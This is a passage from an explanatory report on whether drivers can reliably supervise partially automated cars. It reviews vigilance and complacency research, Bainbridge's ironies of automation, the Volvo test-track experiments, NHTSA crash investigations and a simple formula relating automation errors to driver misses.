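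Researchers disagreed from the start about why observers detect fewer signals over time. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, greater caution is often the whole explanation, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are and adjust. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and a fast stream of events.

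*The vigilance decrement* raises doubts about even those losses, partly because observers in many experiments make too few false alarms for a reliable estimate of sensitivity. It also revives a third explanation, that observers stop attending to the display some of the time. Someone who is daydreaming or looking elsewhere produces neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of caution and lower sensitivity.

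These would be different failures in a car. A driver who has become cautious about intervening sees the car drift toward a barrier but waits a moment longer, expecting it to correct itself as it always has, while a driver who has stopped paying attention doesn't see the drift.

### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Mackworth's observers had only one task, whereas pilots have several at once and drivers usually have a phone within reach. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a study of monitoring by people who also had other work. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch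 those.

The experimenters defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of complacency, and described it as the first empirical demonstration of complacency's effect on performance.

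When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They could see the failures, but they missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. Complacency is therefore a different problem from the vigilance decrement, which appears in people whose only task is to watch.

The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and some of the participants with constant reliability had automation that was constantly poor, so it doesn't quite show that better automation makes people worse monitors. A plausible explanation for the result is that people form an opinion of a system early and stop revising it if nothing changes. A supervised car is consistent in this sense, since it drives the same commute in much the same way every day.

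Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They treat complacency as a matter of where people direct their attention. People with too much to do shift their attention from the task the automation seems to be handling to their other tasks. On this account, people can become complacent without being lazy or having a bad attitude, which fits their conclusion that experts become complacent as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it.

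In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them several minutes ahead when aircraft were on conflicting courses. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had checked for conflicts by hand. In another experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency.

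The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong. People may act on bad advice, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it involves much the same attentional processes as complacency.

The pilots and controllers in this research were assigned their other tasks, whereas drivers usually choose theirs, as the Uber operator in Tempe did when watching a television show. Competing tasks may therefore be easier to remove from a car than from a cockpit. But a driver who is not steering or using the pedals also has more spare attention than a busy pilot, and must find something to do with it.

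### Bainbridge's ironies

A decade before the flight simulation, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation leaves people with work they are badly placed to do. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper deals mainly with industrial plants. It describes engineers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

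Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet the situations that require taking over are unusual and need more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills people had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Drivers who learn in cars that steer themselves could also lack the skills to take over.

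Taking over also requires knowing what is going on. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly has no chance to do this and must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth as showing that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening, but this overstates the decline, which was usually partial. She concluded that an automatic alarm should do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. She also didn't think managers could enforce attention by making operators log the readings, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A rule that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel has the same weakness, because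 they can comply without watching the road.

The more serious irony is that a company installs automation because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. If the computer decides faster and uses more information, the person can't verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge considered this monitoring task impossible.

That part of the argument applies only partly to cars. Any competent driver can see whether the car is in its lane, which is much easier than judging the state of a chemical plant. But the driver often can't tell what the car has failed to detect. In San Antonio, a driver who was looking could have seen the stopped Honda, but no driver could have seen that the cruise control would not brake for it. By the time the car's inaction made that obvious, the car would have covered much of the available distance.

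Bainbridge also worried about automation that hides failures by correcting for them until it no longer can. This happened on a China Airlines flight that lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, so the crew did not realize how serious the problem was. When the autopilot disengaged, the plane rolled right and went into a steep descent. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a car that follows its lane smoothly until it loses the lane does not.

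How much this matters depends on how quickly things go wrong. Bainbridge thought that if a process can be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, it should not be built. Taken literally, this rule would exclude supervised driving at highway speed, which seems too strict because people driving by hand routinely handle hazards that develop in seconds. They manage this largely because they are already steering and paying attention to traffic, so the rule is most persuasive for a driver who has stopped doing both.

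"Ironies of Automation" argues that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training. Yet carmakers sell supervised features to anyone with a driver's license, with no further training required.

Similar ideas appeared elsewhere at the time. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Researchers still use Bainbridge's terms. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her definition of an irony, a solution that makes the original problem larger, to the field of human factors itself.

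### Out of the loop

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defines situation awareness as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next (quoted in Pandey's 2021 doctoral thesis on automated cars, *Buzz Buzz*). On a highway, a driver might see a car ahead change lanes sharply, understand that it is avoiding something, and expect an obstacle in the lane. The Chevrolet's maneuver in San Antonio could have prompted this sequence in a driver who was watching the traffic.

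People who hand a task to automation tend to lose this awareness, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. They notice late that something is wrong, and then need more time to understand the situation before they can take over. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, gives three causes:

- They monitor less, because their vigilance declines or because they trust the system.
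- The automation changes the feedback they get. A driver with both hands off the wheel, for instance, can't feel the car working against a crosswind.
- They process information passively, and people understand a situation less well when they watch it than when they act in it.

Endsley concludes from this that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseer is to be aware of critical information and able to take over by hand. She calls this the automation conundrum. Urmson similarly remarked that drivers get less reliable as the technology gets better, but Endsley bases her conclusion on research in many fields besides driving.

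The conundrum describes how the person performs, and it doesn't imply that the person and the machine together become less safe. In the earlier formula for supervised deaths, *f* × *m*, it predicts that *m* rises as *f* falls, but not by how much. If an update cut *f* by 90% and drivers then missed three times the share of the remaining mistakes, the supervised death rate would still fall by 70%. Critics who cite the conundrum as proof that better automation backfires need evidence that *m* rises at least as fast as *f* falls.

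Situation awareness also takes more than looking at the road. Pandey had people play the video game *Fruit Ninja* while a simulated Level 4 car drove. Those who received vibrations signaling particular road and traffic situations answered more questions about the traffic correctly than the others did, even though they looked up less often. Presumably a driver can also face the road for minutes without taking much in.

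Where people look changes when the car takes over, even if they have nothing else to do. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car and gave them no other task. While driving by hand, they looked consistently at the road. While the car drove, they spent longer looking at a tablet that displayed the speed limit, upcoming hazards and the state of the automation. This wasn't neglect, since the tablet was relevant to the drive and a Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road, but a Level 2 driver who did the same would be failing to supervise.

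### Four problems that look alike

Complacency, more precisely, means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, and so noticing its failures late or not at all. Three other problems can lead to the same crash.

| Problem | What goes wrong | When it tends to appear | Example at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The person detects fewer rare signals as time passes | During long, uneventful watching, even with no other task | After 40 minutes on an empty highway, the driver reacts late to debris |
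| Complacency | The person checks the automation too little | When it has worked steadily and something else competes for attention | The driver reads messages because the car has held its lane all week |
| Loss of situation awareness | The person no longer knows what is happening nearby | After either of the problems above, or after passive watching | The driver looks up at an alert, unaware of a motorcycle alongside |
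| Deliberate misuse | The person knowingly breaks the conditions of use | When the driver wants to do something else and accepts the risk | The driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to silence the warnings |

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Victor Riley use "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, including by people who are trying to do the job properly. In everyday speech, misuse means doing something you know you shouldn't. A driver who trusts a car too much misuses it in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, even without deliberately breaking any rule.

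They also use the term "abuse" for when designers automate a function with little regard for the effect on human performance, making the person's role a by-product of the automation. They argue that this encourages overreliance. The opposite error is "disuse", when people ignore or switch off automation, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Ford was also worried about false alarms when it limited BlueCruise's braking.

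Real cases can belong to more than one row. The Google volunteer who turned around at 65 mph to find a laptop had signed a promise to pay attention, so this was misuse in the everyday sense. But probably few people would do that in the first mile of their first ride, and the car's reliable driving made it seem safe. If complacency is common among experts, and instructions don't prevent it, a company can't assume that most of its customers will keep using the system correctly.

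### When looking away is reasonable

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers were diagnosing complacency. An operator with several things to watch can only check each one from time to time, and it makes sense to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Even an operator who checks as often as they should will miss some failures that happen between checks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that the operator checked less often.

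The reasoning is the same as for any inspection schedule. Suppose that a system fails at random λ times an hour on average, and its supervisor checks it every *T* hours. Each check costs *c* in effort and lost time. Each failure does harm at a rate of *h* per hour until the next check, which comes after *T*/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

and it is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / λ*h*)

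If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes 10 times longer. A supervisor who checks at that interval will take 10 times as long to notice a failure and will look negligent in hindsight, even though the total harm from failures has dropped by 90%.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tested the objection against data in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modeled the best way to sample in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with how participants in an earlier experiment had sampled. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation sampled less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less so. Still, the best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone did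 not excuse poor sampling.

The objection is weaker for cars than for control rooms. My formula assumes that harm grows gradually, which isn't true when a car is closing on a stopped vehicle at 75 mph, because a check that comes a few seconds too late is useless. Glancing at the road also takes very little effort, and the driver isn't the only person who can be harmed. I doubt any calculation would justify how little the Mach-E driver looked at the road before the San Antonio crash.

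Moray and Inagaki's point still matters for design. If drivers look away because they have correctly learned that the car rarely makes mistakes, telling them they are careless won't accomplish much. A designer can instead change what drivers respond to, for example by making the car's mistakes easier to spot or having it signal when its detections are uncertain. Alternatively, the designer can accept that people will check a reliable system only occasionally, and build one that doesn't depend on continuous supervision.

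The 1993 experiment suggests a stranger remedy: varying the automation's reliability. Carmakers are unlikely to make their automated steering periodically worse to keep drivers alert. Bainbridge had already rejected artificial failures because she thought operators would stop trusting the system.

Investigators cannot conclude that a driver was complacent just because the driver missed the car's mistake before a crash. A recording of where the driver was looking in the preceding minutes can be much stronger evidence, which is one reason cabin cameras are useful after a crash as well as before it.

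### From laboratories and cockpits to cars

Almost none of the evidence in this section comes from drivers supervising real cars. Mackworth's observers watched a dial, the participants in the 1993 experiment watched a personal computer screen, and Bainbridge reasoned from studies of process plants and aircraft. The evidence on experts comes largely from pilots and air traffic controllers.

In some ways a driver's task is easier than watching a dial for double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that signals are easier to catch when they are conspicuous, last longer (up to about four seconds), and appear where the observer knows to expect them. A stopped car is far more conspicuous than a double step. The road is also more varied than a dial, and in experiments where observers watched 6 to 36 sources, the vigilance decrement was small or absent over several hours, although observers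 still missed many signals.

Practice may help too. In a 1981 experiment, people who had practiced a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline during the watch. Experienced drivers have had far more practice than that at noticing brake lights, but hardly any at noticing when a car that normally brakes for traffic is not going to brake.

People catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so a driver is more likely to miss a mistake if the automation seldom makes one. In the three vigilance experiments that the Dalhousie review compares, a signal came about every two minutes. By Endsley's figures, Waymo's test cars averaged 5,596 miles in 2017 between disengagements, when the automation stopped driving or a person took over. At 60 mph, that is one every 93 hours. Not every disengagement involved a mistake, and today's systems differ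 widely, but a laboratory can't easily reproduce such a long wait, so the laboratory results may well understate the problem.

People in quite different jobs, including experts, check steady automation less when they have other tasks. The direction of this effect seems to carry over to driving, but its size does not, so a percentage from a flight simulation can't be used to estimate the share of a car's mistakes that its driver will miss. The participants also knew that they were in an experiment and that failures would come, whereas an owner whose car has gone 10,000 miles without a serious mistake has good reason to expect none on the way to work.

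## Whether a driver can step in before a crash

Drivers whose attention has slipped can still prevent a crash if they notice the problem and brake or steer in time. At 70 mph a car travels about 103 feet per second, so a delay of a second or two often determines whether they succeed.

### From seeing a hazard to stopping the car

To correct a supervised car, the driver has to look at the hazard, recognize the danger, realize that the car is not going to respond, choose between braking and steering, and move a hand or foot. The car then needs room to slow down or change lanes. People driving by hand go through the same steps, except that they don't have to judge whether the car will respond on its own.

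The hazard is often visible for long enough that the driver could step in. In San Antonio the driver had a clear line of sight along 1,300 feet of road, or about 12 seconds at the car's speed, according to the NTSB. But from that far away, a stopped car looks much like a moving one. On a quiet highway at night, the main sign that it has stopped is looming, the growth of its image in the driver's eye as the gap closes. For a car of width *w* at distance *D*, approached at speed *v*, the image grows at a rate of about *wv*/*D*². Halving the distance makes it grow four times as fast, so the driver gets most of the evidence that the car has stopped late in the approach.

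People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could spot one in less than half a second of footage, but when only 1% did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Supervised driving is much more like the 1% condition.

Drivers who look away from the road can react more slowly even after they look back. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, people driving by hand glanced at a display inside the car. A hazard appeared only after they had looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often.

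Automation adds a further delay. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 drivers travel through a town at 30 mph in a University of Leeds simulator, sometimes driving by hand and sometimes supervising a hands-free system. Pedestrians stepped into the road and oncoming cars turned across it. Drivers looked at these hazards about equally early either way, but began to brake or steer 0.64 to 1.05 seconds later when the system was driving.

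The researchers had told the drivers that the system could not respond to any hazard, so they had no reason to wait for it to brake. The delay seems to come from supervising the car instead of driving it. People driving by hand often eased off before a pedestrian had stepped out, while supervisors tended to wait until the danger was real. The delay could be longer on a real road, because a hazard appeared about once a minute in the study, which should keep people more alert than an ordinary commute does.

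| Step | Time | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Response after a short glance away, driving by hand | 1.5 seconds | 154 feet |
| Response after a long glance away, driving by hand | 2 seconds | 205 feet |
| Extra delay when a hands-free system is driving | 0.64 to 1.05 seconds | 66 to 108 feet |
| Hard braking to a stop on a dry road, at 0.7 *g* | 4.6 seconds | 234 feet |

These response times come from different experiments at different speeds, so adding them gives only a rough estimate. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs about 390 feet to stop from 70 mph, which requires a clear view of the road 3.8 seconds ahead. Responding one second later increases the distance to about 490 feet. Steering around the obstacle takes less room, if the next lane is free.

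Even when a driver can't avoid the crash, braking a second earlier makes it much less severe. Suppose a driver is traveling at 70 mph when a stationary car comes into view 3 seconds ahead. If the driver starts braking hard after 1.5 seconds, they hit it at about 41 mph. If they start after 2.5 seconds, they hit it at about 62 mph.

Drivers who trust the car to brake face one more problem. They can't tell that it has failed until it passes the point where it would normally have begun to slow. Let *a*₁ be the car's usual deceleration and *a*₂ the hardest braking the driver can manage. The time between the last moment for the car's usual braking and the last moment for the driver's emergency braking is

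*T* = (*v*/2) × (1/*a*₁ − 1/*a*₂)

If a car that usually brakes at 0.3 *g* fails to brake at 70 mph, a driver who can brake at 0.7 *g* has about 3 seconds to notice and get a foot on the pedal. If the car usually brakes at 0.4 *g*, the driver has only 1.7 seconds, barely more than the time a person needs to respond at all. So a driver has much less chance to catch a failure in a car that usually brakes late and firmly than in one that slows early and gently.

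### The test-track experiments

Researchers at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to test whether they would intervene in this situation (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). After drivers had used highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not respond to. Of the 76 drivers included in the crash analysis, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

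The researchers had told these drivers to supervise continuously and to intervene when necessary, and gave most of them classroom training that listed objects in the lane among the things the system could not handle. Reminders that appeared when a driver looked away for too long kept the drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues timed each reaction from video of the same 76 drives. The test car was a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg, and a person in the back seat secretly drove it to simulate the automation. It followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The object was a garbage bag or an inflatable car.

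| Seconds before reaching the object | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | The object came into view for the first time, 206 meters ahead |
| 8 | The car in front hid it again |
| 7.5 | Half of the drivers had shown visible surprise |
| 3.5 | The car in front began to swerve |
| 2.5 | The object was fully visible |
| 1.9 | Half of the drivers with low trust in the automation had begun to steer |
| 1.1 | Half of the drivers with high trust had begun to steer |

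Most drivers noticed something unusual well in advance. They had little to steer around while another car hid the object, so much of their delay in steering was reasonable. The important difference came after the object reappeared, when drivers who trusted the automation to handle it steered 0.8 seconds later than those who didn't. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never had their hands on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

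Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust afterward, 21 crashed. The 30 who reported medium or low trust all avoided the object. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterward that they had expected the automation to act, despite the briefing. The researchers suggest that these drivers tolerated the rapidly growing image of the object because they predicted that the car would brake, as people using adaptive cruise control do when it fails silently behind a braking car.

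Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not. Both groups started steering at about the same time. Holding the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, but most of the delay apparently came from deciding to act.

Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends mainly on understanding the need to act, and that watching the road or holding the wheel does not guarantee it. That is a fair reading of the crashes, but attention also played some part. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour, and fewer of them were looking ahead just before the object first appeared. Looking at an object for the last few seconds does not make up for having followed the traffic poorly until then.

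The 28% figure may also differ from the rate on real roads. The drivers knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and hitting a balloon or a bag is not frightening, so some may have reacted more slowly than they would with a real car ahead of them on a highway. They also rated their trust after the event, and those who hit the object may have said they expected the car to brake partly to explain the collision. On the other hand, they had used the automation for only half an hour, with an experimenter on board, and had just been briefed on its limits. An owner after a year of trouble-free commuting could easily do worse.

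### Limitations and sudden errors

Some failures are much easier for a driver to correct than others. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, distinguishes limitations from misbehaviors. Limitations are predictable boundaries that a driver can understand and handle comfortably. For example, if a feature never attempts to respond to traffic lights, the driver learns to stop for them. Misbehaviors are failures that no ordinary driver could be expected to correct, such as a sudden swerve, or braking or acceleration too fast for the driver to compensate for. Koopman considers misbehaviors design defects and thinks it is wrong to blame the driver for them.

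Koopman gives the example of a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will either be ready to brake at every one or give up on the feature. If it stops at 999 in a row, Koopman doubts that any driver will be ready when it tries to run the thousandth. Someone who passes ten stop signs a day would drive for more than three months before that failure.

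A driver has enough time to step in if the car fails to brake for the thousandth stop sign. At 35 mph, if the car usually slows at a gentle 0.2 *g*, the formula above shows that the driver has almost 3 seconds between the point where the car should have started braking and the point where an emergency stop becomes necessary. An attentive driver could brake in that time, so the obstacle is the driver's expectation that the car will stop. This example is a thought experiment, and nobody has tested it on real drivers over three months, but the Volvo experiments found the same kind of failure after 30 minutes.

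They also show that listing a limitation in a manual, or even teaching it in a classroom, does not ensure that the driver will expect it at the right moment. Training may help more when drivers can recognize the conditions for failure as they approach. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner at predictable failures than at unpredictable ones, and they changed how they monitored the car beforehand. The study was small and the drivers had just been taught what to look for, but it supports Koopman's view that a clear limit is safer than a vague one.

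Some limits are hard to recognize because they are a matter of degree. Koopman asks how worn a lane marking has to be before a camera can't follow it, and when haze becomes fog. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US regulator NHTSA examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, airborne dust or similar conditions impaired the cameras of Teslas using FSD. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

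A driver can see that the sun is low, but not how much it is degrading the camera's view. Only the car can measure that, so it is much better placed to warn the driver when it has reached its limit. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to its detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Sideways movements are the clearest examples of errors that leave a driver no time to respond. A 6-foot-wide car in the middle of a 12-foot lane has 3 feet to spare on each side. If it starts to veer with a sideways acceleration of 0.2 *g*, it crosses the line in about one second, but an attentive driver typically needs 1.5 seconds to respond. At a tenth of that acceleration, the car takes about 3 seconds to cross the line, and most attentive drivers could correct it in time. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver already holding the wheel might resist a sudden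 steering error by reflex, although holding it made no difference when the problem was an object ahead.

Some real crashes have left drivers little time to step in. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), on the agency's long investigation of Autopilot, describes 53 crashes in which the car lost traction while steering itself, for instance on a wet road, and generally left its lane almost immediately. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), from a separate investigation, lists reports of cars running red lights or entering opposing lanes, in some cases "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". When it opened that case, the agency knew of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. Many of the incidents were owners' complaints that it had not yet verified, and the investigation aims in part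 to establish whether drivers had enough time to respond.

Most of the frontal crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation were not sudden. The agency had enough data on 109 of them to estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
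| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds, which is more than an attentive driver needs to stop from 70 mph. Yet in 82% of the incidents for which NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver did not brake or started braking less than a second before impact. Hard braking for one second takes only about 15 mph off a car's speed. These crashes all involve the most familiar failure, a car not stopping for something in its path, so they underrepresent errors such as swerving.

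### A formula for driver and machine together

The f × m formula for supervised deaths extends to crashes of all kinds, with one more term:

crash rate = *f* × *m* + *d*

Now *f* and *m* cover every crash that the automation would cause, not only fatal ones, and *d* is the rate of all other crashes. These include crashes that neither the automation nor its driver could have prevented, such as when the car is stationary and another car hits it from behind.

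Some crashes arise from the handover itself. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the car crashed within 5 seconds. The drivers may have believed that the car was still steering.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the same reasoning to test cars with a safety driver. They argue that a company has to account for both how often its automation fails and how often the driver fails to prevent the consequences. Like Urmson and Endsley, they expect supervision to get harder as the automation matures.

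This example uses invented numbers for a car at three stages of its development. Suppose people driving by hand crash twice per million miles and *d* is zero.

| Stage | Situations the automation would crash in, per million miles (*f*) | Chance that the driver fails to correct one (*m*) | Crashes per million miles | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| Middle | 10 | 30% | 3 | 20% |
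| Late | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | None: safer at any *m* |

In the early stage the automation is poor, but the driver is so wary that the two together crash half as often as a person driving alone. In the middle stage the automation is ten times better, but the two crash three times as often as in the early stage. By the late stage the driver misses most of the automation's mistakes, but it makes so few that the combination is safer than in either earlier stage.

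The break-even column shows the largest *m* at which the supervised car is no more dangerous than ordinary driving. If *h* is the crash rate of people driving by hand, it comes from setting the two rates equal:

*f* × *m* + *d* = *h*, so *m* = (*h* − *d*) / *f*

The middle car's break-even miss rate is 2/10, or 20%, but its drivers miss 30% of its mistakes. The late car would reach the human crash rate only if drivers missed 200% of its mistakes, so it is safer than a person even if the driver is asleep. If other crashes occur at a rate *d* of 0.5 per million miles, the middle car's break-even falls to 15%.

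### Why the middle stage can be the worst

The combined rate rises between versions whenever *m* grows by a larger factor than *f* shrinks. Between the early and middle stages, *f* fell tenfold but *m* rose thirtyfold. Between the middle and late stages, *f* fell tenfold again but *m* only doubled. A second thirtyfold rise was impossible because drivers cannot miss more than 100% of mistakes. For the same reason, *f* × *m* can never exceed *f*. So once the automation alone crashes less often than people do, inattentive drivers cannot make it worse than ordinary driving (leaving *d* aside).

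Early in development, frequent mistakes keep the driver alert, and eventually the automation is good enough to manage without a driver. In between, the car still needs supervision, but its mistakes are too rare to hold the driver's attention. Koopman and Osyk expect this to be the most dangerous period for road testing. They warn against the intuitive policy of relaxing supervision as the system improves, and think test programs may need to make it stricter.

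Such a period may not exist. If drivers of the middle car missed 8% of its mistakes instead of 30%, its crash rate would be 0.8, and each stage would be safer than the one before. Koopman and Osyk's curves of supervisor performance are also hypothetical.

Also, *m* can rise even if drivers stay as attentive as before. Suppose that 99.5 of the early car's 100 dangerous situations per million miles are easy to handle, and the driver misses only 0.5% of those. The remaining 0.5 are sudden swerves that nobody could correct. The car then crashes about once per million miles, and *m* is about 1%. If an update removes 90 of the easy situations, *m* rises to about 5.5% because the swerves make up a larger share of what is left. The crash rate still falls to about 0.55 per million miles.

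So if a company's drivers catch a smaller share of mistakes, the company has to check which mistakes remain before concluding that the drivers have become complacent. Driver monitoring can't prevent crashes caused by errors that are too sudden to correct, so those errors set a minimum crash rate. For a supervised car to match a human driver, the automation has to keep the rate of those errors below *h* − *d* by itself.

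### What is known about real values of m

No published study measures *m* for ordinary customers. Its numerator is the number of crashes in which the automation erred and the driver didn't correct it. Its denominator also includes the times a driver prevented such a crash, and most of those events leave no public record.

Crash investigations therefore can't establish *m*. Of the Autopilot drivers in the 135 incidents with response data, 82% braked late or not at all, but these data include only drivers who crashed. If other drivers had prevented 10,000 similar crashes over the same period, *m* would be about 1%; if they had prevented only 100, it would be about 57%. The data support NHTSA's conclusion that the drivers in these crashes were not sufficiently engaged, but NHTSA did not estimate how often drivers in general fail to prevent a crash.

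The Volvo result is the closest to a direct measurement because the researchers know how many drivers faced the hazard. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed, which gives a 95% confidence interval for *m* of about 19% to 39%. This applies to one kind of hazard, visible for about 3 seconds, and to the first failure each driver encountered. *m* would presumably be lower for a hazard in plain view for 10 seconds and higher for a sudden swerve.

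Still, if drivers miss 28% of a car's mistakes, the formula has the car breaking even when *f* is about 7 per million miles, using the invented human rate of 2 crashes per million miles and *d* at zero. That is one dangerous situation every 140,000 miles, or roughly a decade of driving for a typical American. The Volvo drivers waited half an hour for theirs. Drivers who waited about a decade would probably miss more than 28%, so the automation would have to be even better to break even.

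The crash comparisons that Tesla prepared for European regulators can't be used to calculate *m* either, because they measure the driver and the software together, as *f* × *m* + *d*.

In principle, a company could separate the two by running the same software with and without supervisors on the same roads. The unsupervised cars would give *f* + *d*, and the supervised ones *f* × *m* + *d*. The company could estimate *d* by analyzing who or what caused each crash, then subtract it from both figures and divide to get *m*. Tesla now operates both kinds of car, but its robotaxis cover a small area, may use different software from customers' cars, and have driven too few miles for a precise comparison.

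## What drivers do on the road when the car steers

Researchers can't easily count the system's mistakes that ordinary drivers miss, so they have studied attention. Since about 2016, several teams have put cameras in cars with partial automation and recorded where people looked, what they did with their hands and how fast they reacted to a signal. Most teams that filmed eyes and hands found that drivers watched the road less closely with the automation on than when driving by hand. But several teams that measured mental workload or brain activity found no such decline, and one group at MIT concluded that Tesla drivers were watching well.

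Most of these studies used cars built between about 2016 and 2020. The cars steered mainly on highways, and the Volvos and Teslas among them monitored attention by detecting whether the driver's hands were on the wheel.

### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, and MIT's AgeLab lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 commuters around Boston, who each had a car for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, steers and controls speed but requires the driver to hold the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers drove the car as they would their own.

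Trained analysts then reviewed the video of highway driving above 25 mph. They noted when drivers held or used a phone, pressed buttons or the screen, ate, groomed, reached for something, or had both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, split the volunteers into three groups because Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the trial. Group A (10 people) drove before either update. Group B (10) drove after the first, which made the steering cut out less often. Group C (9) drove after the second, which made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent.

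| Group | Weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time spent on other tasks, driving by hand | Time spent on other tasks, with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A | 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B | 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
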